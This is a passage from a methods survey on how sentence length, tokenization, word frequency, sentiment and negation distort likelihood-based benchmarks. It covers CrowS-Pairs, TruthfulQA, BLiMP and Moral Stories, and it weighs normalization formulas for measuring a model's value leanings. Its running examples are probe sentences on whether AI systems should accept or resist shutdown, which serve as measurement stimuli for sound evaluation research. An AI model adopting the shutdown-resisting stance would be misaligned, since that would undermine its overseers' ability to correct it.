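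Many of these problems concern what counts as a stereotype and have no direct equivalent in a value test, so the 3% figure does not apply there. Others are ordinary confounds. One StereoSet item about a mover compares "He was huge and gruff" with an eleven-token sentence about a woman carefully moving someone's belongings, so the two differ in length, gender, sentiment and specificity. In a CrowS-Pairs item, a construction worker's "wheelbarrow" or "wheelchair" is stuck in gravel. A model will assign "wheelbarrow" a higher likelihood because the word is more common in writing about construction sites, whatever the model's associations with disability.

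A less obvious fault arises when a sentence states a trait that writers treat as the default. Writers seldom mention that a man is straight or that a child is white, so "the young straight man" is an unusual phrase, and a model may assign a higher likelihood to "the young gay man" for that reason alone. This reporting bias, described earlier, can also lower the scores of universally accepted values.

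Another CrowS-Pairs item reads "Vince was poor so he had very little money", with "rich" in the other version. A model may assign the "poor" version a higher likelihood only because of what the word means. A value pair has the same fault if both sentences give a reason that fits only one of them, as in "AI systems should accept/resist being shut down because their operators have the final say".

Blodgett and colleagues also found that the second sentence in a pair sometimes negates the first, sometimes asserts the opposite and sometimes says something unrelated. In a value test, "should not accept shutdown" and "should resist shutdown" likewise express different positions, and the first adds a negation.

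This audit did not test any models, so it cannot show how much each fault changes a score. A later survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), applied seven automatic measures to all 1,508 CrowS-Pairs items and was more favourable. It considers the collection a sound probe of bias but warns that any conclusion must account for differences in sentiment and polarity. It also found that the gaps varied between types of bias and recommends reporting them by category. Automatic measures also need checking, because a sentiment tool may rate a group's name as negative.

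### How an average near 50% can mislead

CrowS-Pairs summarizes a model's results as the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher. The original method scored only the words that the two sentences share, to allow for some group names being more common than others. *MASCRDM* (2026), a system for reducing risks in model training, instead calculates the percentage from summed log-probabilities, which include the changed words, and treats a value near 50 as a sign that the model has no systematic preference.

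Blodgett and colleagues object that the benchmarks neither explain why 50% is the ideal score nor balance their pairs so that 50% would mean "unbiased". If GPT-2 medium's stereotype percentages applied to all 511 pairs with unequal token counts, the target would score higher in about 78 of the 282 pairs where it is longer and 204 of the 229 where it is shorter, for an average of 55%. That average suggests a mild preference that neither group of pairs shows. If 64% of the targets were longer instead of 55%, the average would be almost exactly 50% with no change in the model.

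Opposite leanings can also cancel out in an average. A model might assign a higher likelihood to the deferential sentence in 90% of pairs about shutdown and 10% of pairs about following unethical orders. If the set has equal numbers of each kind, the average is 50%, the same as for a model that chooses at random.

Random choice is the easiest of these cases to detect. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in Goa, also checks whether the model prefers meaningful sentences to meaningless ones. If a model fails this check and scores near 50% on stereotypes, the score is probably due to poor knowledge of the language. Passing doesn't rule out large errors that cancel out. To find those, a researcher has to report results separately by length and topic. The size of the margins also matters, because the percentage counts a margin of 0.1 the same as a margin of 10.

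### Vocabulary and sentiment in moral stories

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to value pairs. It contains about 12,000 short stories written by crowdworkers. Each story gives a social norm, a situation and a person's goal, followed by two actions that achieve the goal, one respecting the norm and one breaking it. Each action has a consequence. In one story, Jan wants a dog and either adopts one from a shelter or buys one from a puppy mill.

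The researchers anticipated some confounds. They told the writers to avoid morally loaded words such as "steal" when describing actions, and the moral and immoral actions both average about 15 tokens. To find out whether other cues remained, they trained a RoBERTa classifier to label single actions as moral or immoral, and divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways:

- The first put the stories with the most unusual norms in the test set.
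- The second found the 100 words most characteristic of either moral or immoral actions and chose test stories with as few of them as possible. Training stories contained 2.63 of these words on average and test stories none.
- The third tested the classifier on stories whose two actions had the most similar wording.

The classifier's accuracy was 84% with unusual norms, 79% without the characteristic words and 80% with similar wording. Vocabulary seems to have helped the classifier, though perhaps not by much. This comparison is imperfect because each way of dividing the data also changes the training stories. The 79% accuracy cannot all be attributed to moral understanding, because removing 100 words leaves many other cues. When the classifier was also given the norm, its accuracy on the test set without the characteristic words rose to 88%, which suggests that it could relate an action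 to a rule.

Sentiment was a much stronger cue. When the classifier was also given the consequences, it was right 99% of the time on all three test sets, and it did almost as well with the consequences and no other context. Emelin and colleagues attribute this to the writers' habit of giving moral actions happy outcomes and immoral actions unhappy ones, which they say is arguably how things mostly go in reality. Sentiment may therefore be partly what distinguishes moral from immoral actions, because actions are often wrong due to the harm they cause. Still, a researcher who compares the likelihoods of whole stories will also be comparing happy endings with unhappy ones.

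These results come from a classifier trained on labelled examples, and such a classifier will use any cue that separates the two groups. A base model is not trained to separate them, so even a cue that identifies immoral actions perfectly could raise, lower or not affect the log-probability the model assigns to them.

### Choosing the true answer without the question

Another kind of audit hides part of the test, such as the question. TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and its original multiple-choice version lists one correct answer with several incorrect ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) showed that two simple rules could in theory find the correct answer 79.6% of the time without the question. One rule eliminates any answer that implies another answer on the list, and the other picks the odd one out. A working version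 reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for guessing.

A model can apply either rule only when it sees the whole list of answers. The original scoring method calculated the log-probability of each answer separately, so neither rule could affect it. The rules became a problem when researchers began showing models all the answers at once. An audit of one scoring method may therefore reveal little about another.

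Lin, Chua and Evans, who maintain TruthfulQA, responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer of similar length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, so the three researchers concluded that the extra options in the original had not helped models much. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing is right half the time with only two answers.

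In the new version, the answers alone still contain cues to which one is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on half of the answer pairs, without the questions, and it chose the correct answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Some of that accuracy may reflect factual knowledge, since an answer like "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is doubtful even without the question.

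Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, largely avoided this problem by using six features that carry little meaning: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging, word count, average word length and variety of words. A simple statistical classifier using only these features identified the correct answers 68.9% of the time. Negation contributed the most, since 25% of correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of incorrect ones. The average lengths were close, at 9.4 and 8.6 words, so matching length had not balanced the other features.

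As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, some of the negation in the true answers is appropriate, because when a question assumes something false, the true answer is often that nothing happens. In other benchmarks, the cue is plainly an accident of how they were built. For example, in HaluEval QA, a test for false statements by models, the false answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

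The same audit would work on value pairs. A researcher could train a small classifier to guess which of the two opposed values a sentence expresses from its length, hedges and negations alone. High accuracy would mean that these features correlate with the value expressed. Low accuracy would be less informative, because the classifier might not have been given the relevant feature. It could also miss large differences that point one way in half the pairs and the other way in the rest. Neither result would show how much the features change a base model's margin.

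Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. This left 476 of 790 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to chance. The proportion kept varied widely by topic, from 78 of the 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category to 3 of 16 about nutrition and only 1 of 10 about politics. Cleaning a set of value pairs in this way might reduce the surface differences mainly by removing most of the pairs about one value.

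## Scores adjusted for length and word frequency

Deleting pairs until the surface differences disappear can leave very few pairs. Normalization keeps every pair and adjusts the scores with a formula based on sentence length, word frequency, or both. Researchers developed most of these formulas to predict which sentences people find acceptable or to pick the right answers to multiple-choice questions. They could check those results against people's judgments or the correct answers, but a value test has no known result to check against.

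In the table below, p is the sentence's log-probability, ℓ is its number of tokens and B is its number of bytes. A token's frequency is its share of all tokens in a large body of text, and u is the sum of the log frequencies of the sentence's tokens.

| Score | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability per token | p / ℓ | Tokens cost the same on average in long and short sentences |
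| Per-byte score | p / B | Cost is proportional to the amount of text, however a tokenizer splits it |
| PenLP | p / ((5 + ℓ) / 6)^0.8 | Cost grows with length, but more slowly than in proportion |
| SLOR | (p − u) / ℓ | A rare word lowers p by exactly as much as it lowers u, and what remains is proportional to length |
| MORCELA | (p − βu + γ) / ℓ | Both corrections differ between models, and human ratings show how large they should be |
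| Pointwise mutual information | p in a given context − p in a neutral context | Whatever makes the sentence likely in the neutral context is irrelevant to the test |

### Dividing by length

The simplest formula, dividing the sum by the number of tokens, corrects the comparison for the pair about ice. The wrong sentence, "That ice resembles", has the higher sum (−34.5, against −36.0 for "That ice vaporized"), but the right one has the higher mean (−7.2 over five tokens, against −8.6 over four). Many researchers still rely on this correction. For example, *CxMP* (2026), a test of whether models understand grammatical constructions, divides by the number of tokens to reduce length bias.

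The correct result for the ice pair depends on how GPT-2 splits a word. Suppose another model treats "vaporized" as a single token and gives both sentences the same totals as before. The mean for the grammatical sentence is then −36.0 / 4 = −9.0, and the ungrammatical sentence scores higher again. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) makes the general point that two models can assign the same log-likelihood to every string and still get different per-token scores.

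Per-byte scores avoid this problem because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. In English a byte is nearly always one character, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025) notes. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, uses a version called bits per byte, which is −p divided by B and by the natural log of 2. But "vaporized" and "resembles" both have nine letters, and each sentence has 19 characters, including spaces and the full stop. The per-byte scores are therefore −1.89 and −1.82, so the ungrammatical sentence scores higher, though it scores lower under another reasonable measure of length.

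The mean ranks the pair correctly largely because of the token "ized", which is fairly easy to predict after "vapor". Its log-probability is −5.3, while the other four tokens average −7.7, so it lowers the sum but raises the mean. A word that is split into several tokens often raises the mean in this way, whether or not it belongs in the sentence.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found a case where this gain decides every comparison. They tested small models at many points in training on verbs such as "admire", which is one token, and "admires", which is two. With summed log-probabilities, the models at first favoured the one-token plural and later improved at matching the verb to its subject. With the mean, the two-token singular always scored higher after the early stages of training, whatever the subject. They concluded that the correction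 was too strong. For example, suppose the first piece of a two-token verb scores −9 and its ending −1, while a competing one-token verb scores −8. The two-token verb has the lower sum (−10 against −8) but the higher mean (−5 against −8). Michaelov and Arnett scored only the verb, and in a whole sentence the other tokens would dilute the effect.

### Why proportional corrections miss

Ueda and colleagues tested two of these formulas in the split-by-length audit described earlier. With GPT-2, the mean score rose with token count and the PenLP score fell, so neither makes sentences of different lengths comparable. The mean's accuracy on sentence pairs still varied with the difference in token count. PenLP's accuracy was fairly steady for BLiMP and CrowS-Pairs but varied for COMPS, the test about the properties of things. Ueda and colleagues therefore advise against relying on either formula.

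The trends probably run in opposite directions because the first few tokens of a sentence are the hardest to predict. Suppose every sentence gets a penalty of 12 units for its opening and 3 more for each token. These invented figures illustrate the effect on two equally ordinary sentences of 4 and 16 tokens, about the lengths of the loose shutdown pair.

| Score | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | Sentence favoured |
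|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −24 | −60 | Short |
| PenLP | −17.4 | −22.0 | Short |
| Mean per token | −6.0 | −3.75 | Long |
| Sum plus 12, then divided by length | −3.0 | −3.0 | Neither |

The mean favours the long sentence because it spreads the extra log probability lost at the start over more tokens. PenLP makes a smaller correction, so the short sentence keeps some of its advantage, though less when the lengths are close. With the same invented figures, going from 10 tokens to 11 lowers the sum by 3 and PenLP by only about 0.35. This may be why PenLP worked well on two collections whose pairs usually differ by a token or two. The remaining advantage is larger in a pair as unequal as the loose one.

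The adjustment in the last row of the table removes the bias entirely, but only because the starting penalty is known. With a real model, the researcher has to estimate it.

### Subtracting word frequency

Length formulas do not correct for rare words. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) give the example of "the cat is big" and "the yak is big", which are equally acceptable and equally long, though the second is less probable. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, subtracts the log frequency of every token from the sentence's log probability, then divides by length. If "yak" is a thousand times rarer than "cat", this subtraction raises the yak sentence's score by 6.9 natural-log units relative to the cat sentence's.

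Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is also the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the tokens before it. For a single token, this is log p(token | preceding tokens) − log p(token), which measures how much the preceding words raise or lower the token's probability compared with its overall frequency. A sentence gets a high SLOR score when its words are much more likely in context than they are in general.

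Which formula works best depends on the model. Lau and colleagues machine-translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into four other languages and back, which left many of them slightly odd, and asked people to rate how natural all 250 versions sounded. For a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, SLOR correlated with the ratings at 0.53 and PenLP at 0.42. For GPT-2, PenLP did better, at 0.56 compared with 0.38 for SLOR. GPT-2's raw score correlated at 0.33 and its mean per token at 0.34. For comparison, one rater's judgments correlated with the average of the others' at 0.75. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) calls SLOR a heuristic device, which seems fair because its advantage over PenLP did not hold for GPT-2.

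SLOR also needs token frequencies from the model's training text, which developers often don't release. Hu and colleagues used a public sample of web pages instead.

### Fitting the corrections to human ratings

SLOR fixes the size of both corrections in advance. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, estimate them for each model separately. Their formula, MORCELA, is:

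acceptability ∝ (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here β sets how much of the word frequency to subtract, and γ changes the score by an amount that matters more in short sentences. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. To find the two values, the researchers fit a linear regression that predicts human ratings from p / ℓ, u / ℓ and 1 / ℓ:

rating ≈ a(p / ℓ) + b(u / ℓ) + c(1 / ℓ) + d

They then set β = −b / a and γ = c / a.

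The ratings cover 1,450 English sentences from a linguistics journal, in matched pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that are equally plausible. Native speakers scored each sentence from 1 to 7, and the scores were adjusted for differences in how people use the scale. The researchers tested 16 base models from two families, Pythia and OPT, and measured the correlation on sentences they had left out of the fit. To estimate a ceiling for the correlation, they split the raters into two random groups, whose average ratings correlated at 0.860.

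For every model, MORCELA scores correlated better with the ratings than SLOR or raw log-probability did. The largest gains were 0.33 over raw log-probability and 0.17 over SLOR, for the two biggest Pythia models. Even so, those two models' MORCELA scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.66. The table shows how the fitted values change with model size.

| Model | β (frequency) | γ (length) | Correlation with ratings |
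|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.892 | 8.2 | 0.375 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.756 | 11.0 | 0.613 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.645 | 11.6 | 0.664 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 0.611 | 14.2 | 0.653 |

Every γ is positive, so dividing by length alone overcorrects and unfairly favors long sentences. γ can be read as an estimate of the starting penalty in the invented example, since early tokens have little context to make them predictable. Fitting γ alone brought most of the improvement over SLOR, while fitting β alone brought little or none. Fitting both was still worthwhile for every model except the smallest.

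Every β is below 1, so SLOR also overcorrects for frequency, and does so more in larger models. If one sentence has a word a hundred times rarer than its counterpart in the other, SLOR adds 4.6 units to the first sentence's score before dividing by length. For the largest Pythia model, the fitted correction is 3.0. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models' better use of context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but common in an article about that compound, and a model that uses context well will give it a higher probability there. They checked this explanation by measuring how steeply each Pythia model's predictions worsen for rarer tokens in ordinary text. Models whose predictions worsened less steeply generally needed less frequency correction.

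The most useful finding for value research is that no single correction suits every model. The fitted values are less useful because they come from two model families that are several years old, and Tjuatja and colleagues warn that the values could change with larger and more varied data. If the trend continues, current base models may well need less frequency correction than these older ones, but this has to be measured.

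### Ranking unmatched sentences

A researcher with a good enough correction might hope to compare any accepting sentence with any resisting one, without matching them. Hu and colleagues tested the equivalent for grammar in the comparison of pooled sentences described earlier.

Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the proportion of grammatical sentences that score above a threshold against the proportion of ungrammatical sentences that do, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every grammatical sentence scores higher than every ungrammatical one.

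None of their five formulas exceeded 0.75, even with a model of 70 billion parameters. SLOR and the mean per token did best. The other three were the raw sum, the sum minus u without dividing by length, and the sum minus the log probability of picking the same tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The last formula adds the log of the vocabulary size for every token, which is 10.8 units for GPT-2.

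With an AUC of 0.75, the average could still be meaningful. If accepting sentences scored higher than resisting ones three times in four, a large sample would show the difference clearly. Identifying its cause would be harder, and for that it matters why normalization helps in grammar tests.

Hu and colleagues argue that it helps by reducing the variation in message probability. Let X be a sentence's log-probability and Y the quantity the formula subtracts, with standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y and a correlation of ρ. The variance after subtraction is:

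σ²(X − Y) = σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

This variance is smaller than the original only if σ_Y is less than 2ρσ_X. With standard deviations of 10 for X and 12 for Y and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls from 100 to 28. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 124. The condition probably holds for word frequency, because sentences with low log-probabilities tend to be longer and have rarer words. Hu and colleagues derived this result for the two formulas that subtract without dividing by length. They only suggest that something similar explains how the mean and SLOR behave.

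Variation in message probability is a nuisance when testing grammar, but in a value pair it includes the relative odds of the two stances. A formula that reduces this variation may therefore remove the effect of length, part of the value contrast, or both. A higher AUC on grammar doesn't show which.

Hu and colleagues also note that correcting for word frequency would make the comparison worse if the grammatical sentences used only common words and the ungrammatical ones only rare words, because subtracting frequency would raise the ungrammatical sentences' scores. They expect this only in deliberately constructed sets, but value pairs could match the pattern by accident. If the sentences accepting shutdown use everyday words and those resisting it use technical ones, SLOR will raise the score of every resisting sentence, probably by too much.

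### Subtracting the probability in a neutral context

Researchers can also calculate pointwise mutual information for a whole sentence. They score the sentence once after the context of interest and once after a neutral context, then subtract the second score from the first.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) developed this method in *Surface Form Competition* to correct for the competition described earlier between wordings of the same answer. One of their questions asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which is not one of the options. They also report that GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A.".

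Their formula is:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral context)

For an item that begins "The bar closed because", the neutral context is "because". This short phrase is used because probabilities calculated with no context varied wildly.

The adjusted score depends much less on wording. After "The bar closed because", "It was 3 AM" has a log-probability of about −16 and a version with "3:30AM" has one of about −20, although both are good explanations. When Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order and scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, both scores were about −12. In theory, subtracting the neutral score ranks the options the same way as this reversal, because mutual information is symmetric.

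On 16 multiple-choice tests, the method gave the best or joint-best accuracy on between 62.5% and 87% of them, depending on the size of the model. But it lost clearly on some. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model on three tests:

| Test | Raw probability | Mean per token | Neutral context subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
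| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange even without context, so subtracting the probability of the ending alone discards useful information. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which are likely in any context.

A value sentence scored on its own has no context to compare with a neutral one, so the researcher has to supply a context, for example by introducing an AI assistant that has been asked about shutdown. Suppose the accepting sentence scores −30 in this context and −33 in the neutral one, while the resisting sentence scores −28 and −29. Subtracting the neutral scores gives +3 for acceptance and +1 for resistance, which favours acceptance even though the resisting sentence is about seven times as probable in the assistant's context.

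The raw margin compares how likely the model is to write each sentence in that context, so differences in wording still affect it. The adjusted margin measures how much introducing the assistant shifts the model towards one sentence. The subtraction removes the effect of one stance having more possible wordings than the other, to the extent that this effect is the same in both contexts. It also removes any leaning that both contexts share, so a model that favoured acceptance equally strongly in both would have an adjusted margin of about zero. Subtraction is therefore useful for studying how a persona changes a model's leanings, but poorly suited to measuring its leanings without one.

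### Choosing and fitting a formula without a right answer

People who run multiple-choice tests handle these disagreements by choosing a formula for each test. *OLMES* leaves scores unnormalized for two of its tests, divides them by the number of characters for five, and subtracts the answer's score in a neutral context for three. The choice depends partly on which formula gives models the best accuracy. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows a similar scheme and leaves BLiMP scores unadjusted.

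Value pairs have no correct answer, so accuracy can't guide the choice of formula. A researcher who tries five formulas on a set of pairs may get two results that favour acceptance and three that favour resistance, and can report whichever is more interesting. Choosing the formula before scoring anything, and reporting the raw margins as well, helps prevent this. If the direction of the result changes between reasonable formulas, the pairs don't support a conclusion about direction.

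MORCELA has the same difficulty in a stronger form, because it needs human ratings to set β and γ, and there is no neutral rating of how probable a stance should be. Acceptability ratings are available, but both sentences in a good value pair are fully acceptable. A score designed to predict acceptability should therefore ideally be equal for the two, and any difference would count as an error. Ratings of how much people agree with each stance would be worse, since fitting to them would pull the model's scores towards human opinion and hide the differences the researcher wants to find.

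One possible substitute is to estimate the corrections from sentences that express no value, such as "The museum opens at nine on weekdays". The researcher would score several thousand of them with the model under test and fit:

p ≈ a + bℓ + cu

The adjusted score of a value sentence is then its actual log-probability minus the log-probability this equation predicts from its length and word frequencies. This method needs no human ratings and, as Tjuatja and colleagues recommend, produces corrections for the particular model. It can be tested on new neutral pairs with unequal lengths, where the adjusted margins should average about zero.

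A correction could pass that test and still be wrong for value sentences. In their audit, Ueda and colleagues found that extra tokens affected some grammatical constructions far more than others, and sentences with "should" may differ from descriptions of opening hours in the same way. Long neutral sentences may also come from different kinds of document than short ones, in which case b would include some of the effect of register. The best neutral sentences would therefore probably resemble the value sentences in everything but the value, for example "Visitors should use the side entrance".

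The method is also imprecise for any one pair. If the equation typically misses a sentence's log-probability by 8 units, it will miss the difference between two sentences by about 11, far more than most margins of interest. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces this error to about 1.1, if the errors are independent and not biased toward one value. Fitting on neutral sentences is probably the best available way to correct an average for length, but it is too imprecise for comparisons based on only a handful of pairs.

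### What the formulas leave in and what they take out

White and Arase warn that a sentence's likelihood can reflect its naturalness, its length and how expected its words are, as well as its grammar. The formulas based on length and frequency adjust for only some of these factors. None has a term for sentiment, hedging, politeness or register, and they account for specificity only through extra tokens or rarer words. Suppose two sentences have the same number of tokens and equally common words, but one is a courteous request and the other a blunt order. SLOR and MORCELA will subtract the same amount from both, so the whole effect of politeness will remain in the margin between their scores.

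Subtracting each sentence's score in a neutral context can remove some of these effects, but only if they are equally strong in both contexts. The effect of politeness is probably not equally strong when the other context introduces a helpful assistant, because that introduction makes polite wording more likely. The adjusted margin would then favour the politer sentence, whatever its stance.

A researcher could add politeness or sentiment to the regression on neutral sentences if they could measure it reliably. The overlap between features, described earlier, makes this difficult. If hedged sentences in the sample are nearly always longer, the regression cannot separate the effect of hedging from that of the extra tokens.

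Length formulas can contribute little when the wording is well controlled, as in the tight shutdown pair. "Accept" and "resist" both have six letters, so the two sentences have the same number of bytes and probably the same number of tokens. Dividing both scores by the same number changes the size of the margin but not its direction, which only a frequency correction can change.

In this pair, a frequency correction acts on the word that expresses the value. In the earlier invented example, "accept" was four times as probable as "resist" after "AI systems should", which added 1.39 to the margin. The rest of the sentence contributed −2.30, so the total was −0.92. If "accept" is also four times as common as "resist" in general, SLOR subtracts 1.39, and the margin becomes −2.30 before division by length. This correction is sensible if "accept" is common because websites accept cookies and shops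 accept cards. But if it is common partly because the training text favours acceptance in many situations, including some like shutdown, the correction removes part of what the researcher set out to measure.

The risk is greatest when a single word expresses the whole value, as in the rankings of value words by Christian and colleagues. Suppose "freedom" appears ten times as often in one model's training text as in another's because the writers of that text care more about freedom, and the first model is ten times as likely to name freedom as the greatest thing ever. Subtracting each model's own training frequency, as Tjuatja and colleagues did for Pythia, would make the two models look identical. Subtracting frequencies from one shared collection of text, as Hu and colleagues did, would preserve the whole difference, including any part that comes from a brand name or a song title. A researcher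 has to decide which sources of the difference count as part of the value before choosing a frequency table, because frequencies alone don't show why a word is common.

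## Experiments that change the wording and keep the contrast

Researchers can directly measure how much a surface feature contributes to a score by changing that feature in many sentences, keeping the contrast under test, and comparing the scores before and after. Normalization instead estimates the contribution and subtracts the estimate.

### Common, rare and very rare words

White and Arase did this for word frequency with FreqBLiMP, the version of BLiMP described earlier that uses common, rare and very rare words. It has 67,000 pairs at each level. They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives but kept names and function words such as "the". In the table, a higher Zipf value means a more common word, and accuracy is averaged over seven base models, scored by likelihood.

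| Level | Zipf range | Example (grammatical / ungrammatical verb) | Tokens per sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5 to 5.5 | Andrea isn't avoided / responded by Irene | 9.7 | 77.5% |
| Rare | 2.4 to 3.2 | All fitters are lauded / toiled by most laymen | 12.8 | 76.9% |
| Very rare | 1.2 to 2.2 | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman | 14.0 | 76.0% |

Log-probability per word dropped by an average of 2.58, and by at least 2.20 in every model. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points (Qwen2.5 7B) to 2.6 points (Gemma-4 31B), because most of the penalty for rarity cancels within a pair. The two sentences about the gasman, for example, share every word except the verb, and both verbs come from the same frequency band.

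A value pair lacks this protection unless the researcher builds it in. The FreqBLiMP sentences average about eight words, so a drop of 2.58 per word lowers the whole sentence's score by about 20 units. Only three or four of those words changed, so each very rare word accounts for roughly six units. In the pair "AI systems should obey shutdown orders" and "AI systems should flout shutdown orders", the much rarer verb, "flout", appears in only one sentence. If "flout" lowered the score by even half as much as the rarest words in FreqBLiMP, the penalty would exceed the average margin between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, which is about 2.6 units at that level.

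Rare words also split into more tokens, so the very rare sentences average four more tokens than the common ones, with almost the same number of words. To see whether this explained the loss of accuracy, White and Arase matched common and very rare pairs by token count. The average loss grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, so the extra tokens are not the cause. However, matching kept only about a third of the pairs. The check also measured only accuracy, so it is still unclear how much of the 2.58 units comes from rarity and how much from the extra tokens.

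Familiar phrases mattered little for the grammar comparison. The researchers extracted combinations such as a verb and its object and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. In the original BLiMP, 9.3% of the combinations were missing from the corpus, compared with 86.3% in the very rare sentences, yet accuracy fell by only 3.7 points between the two sets. This result is less reassuring for the tight shutdown pair. Both sentences in a grammar pair usually contain much the same combinations, whereas "resist being shut down" may be a stock phrase while "accept being shut down" is not.

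### Contrasts that depend on one word

The average loss was small, but accuracy changed much more on some tests. With very rare words instead of common ones, accuracy fell by 14.1 points, from 79.9%, on one test of passive verbs and by 7.5 points, from 97.4%, on matching "himself" or "herself" to the gender of a noun. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points on agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a relative clause.

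The losses are largest where the right answer depends on how a particular word is used. For example, "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman" is wrong because "loll" doesn't take an object. Agreement depends less on such details because a word's ending often shows whether it is singular or plural, even if the word is unfamiliar. White and Arase suggest that rare words can even help with agreement by removing misleading phrases. In one of their common-word sentences, a lieutenant "had shoved most sergeants", and the plural "sergeants" directly before the next verb makes "have" more likely, although the subject is singular. The rare-word version contains "zombis", which is less likely to lead into a familiar phrase.

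The contrast between opposed values nearly always depends entirely on what the words mean. For example, nothing in the form of "accept" or "resist" indicates which one favours shutdown. A researcher could balance rarity by using two rare verbs, such as "acquiesce" and "demur", but a model that has learned both verbs poorly may hardly distinguish the stances. Two common verbs of similar frequency are probably better.

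Some of the decline comes from the sentences themselves. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs, mostly from contrasts on which the models had declined. On those contrasts, their decisions matched the intended answer 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. With the very rare words, they also answered "can't decide" about twice as often, increasingly because they didn't know the words. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence, the models' decline, measured by asking them whether each sentence was acceptable, shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. A value test with obscure vocabulary would need a similar check that readers can tell which stance each sentence takes.

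### Pairs rebuilt with equal token counts

Ueda and colleagues, whose audit found large differences between pairs with equal and unequal token counts, also rebuilt the affected BLiMP contrasts. They called the new set FairBLiMP. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical partner from a template.
2. Split both sentences into tokens with the tokenizer of every model in the comparison.
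3. Keep the pair if the two counts are equal for every model.
4. Otherwise, replace the differing words in the ungrammatical sentence and check again, giving up after ten attempts.

The new set changed some model rankings. The table shows accuracy on two contrasts. The first, "Inchoative", tests which verbs can describe a change without naming its cause, as "melt" does in "the ice melted". The second tests which verbs need a living subject.

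| Model | Inchoative, original | Inchoative, equal tokens | Living subject, original | Living subject, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65.3% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 67.1% |
| BERT | 59.8% | 73.3% | 81.8% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa | 76.2% | 76.4% | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| ELECTRA | 63.2% | 69.2% | 79.3% | 74.3% |

BERT was originally last on the Inchoative contrast, 16.4 points behind RoBERTa, but it came second, 3.1 points behind, when the sentences in each pair had equal token counts. Token count probably explains most of this change, because BERT had already scored 71.5% on the original pairs that happened to have equal counts.

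The results for living subjects need another explanation. GPT-2 went from first place to last, but every model's accuracy fell, and RoBERTa's fell by more than eight points. Unequal token counts cannot explain RoBERTa's fall, because in the original set it scored between 79% and 82% whether the grammatical sentence was longer, shorter or the same length. The regenerated sentences probably differ from the old ones in some other way, such as the frequency or typical use of their words, since choosing new words to equalize one feature can easily change another.

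A set matched for one tokenizer may also be unmatched for another. Of the 63,236 pairs in the audit from COMPS, a collection about the properties of things, 20,608 had equal token counts for RoBERTa, 24,691 for BERT, 29,592 for GPT-2 and 30,186 for ELECTRA. Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a new set whenever the models under comparison change, which prevents direct comparison of results between studies. Each additional model also makes suitable pairs harder to find.

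The algorithm is also difficult to apply to values because the differing words in a value pair express the stance, and only a few near-synonyms can replace them. A grammar template can accept hundreds of verbs, so the program can keep trying verbs until the token counts match. Changing the shared words in a value pair doesn't help, since that adds or removes the same number of tokens on both sides. If "resist" were two tokens and "accept" one, a researcher could try "oppose" or "refuse", but each has a slightly different meaning. Discarding mismatched pairs would be simpler, but could eliminate most of the pairs about some values.

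### Politically marked terms for the same question

When both sentences in a grammar pair contain the same rare words, the effect of that rarity on likelihood mostly cancels. The effect of shared words may not cancel between sentences that express opposing stances, because some words are more common on one side of a debate.

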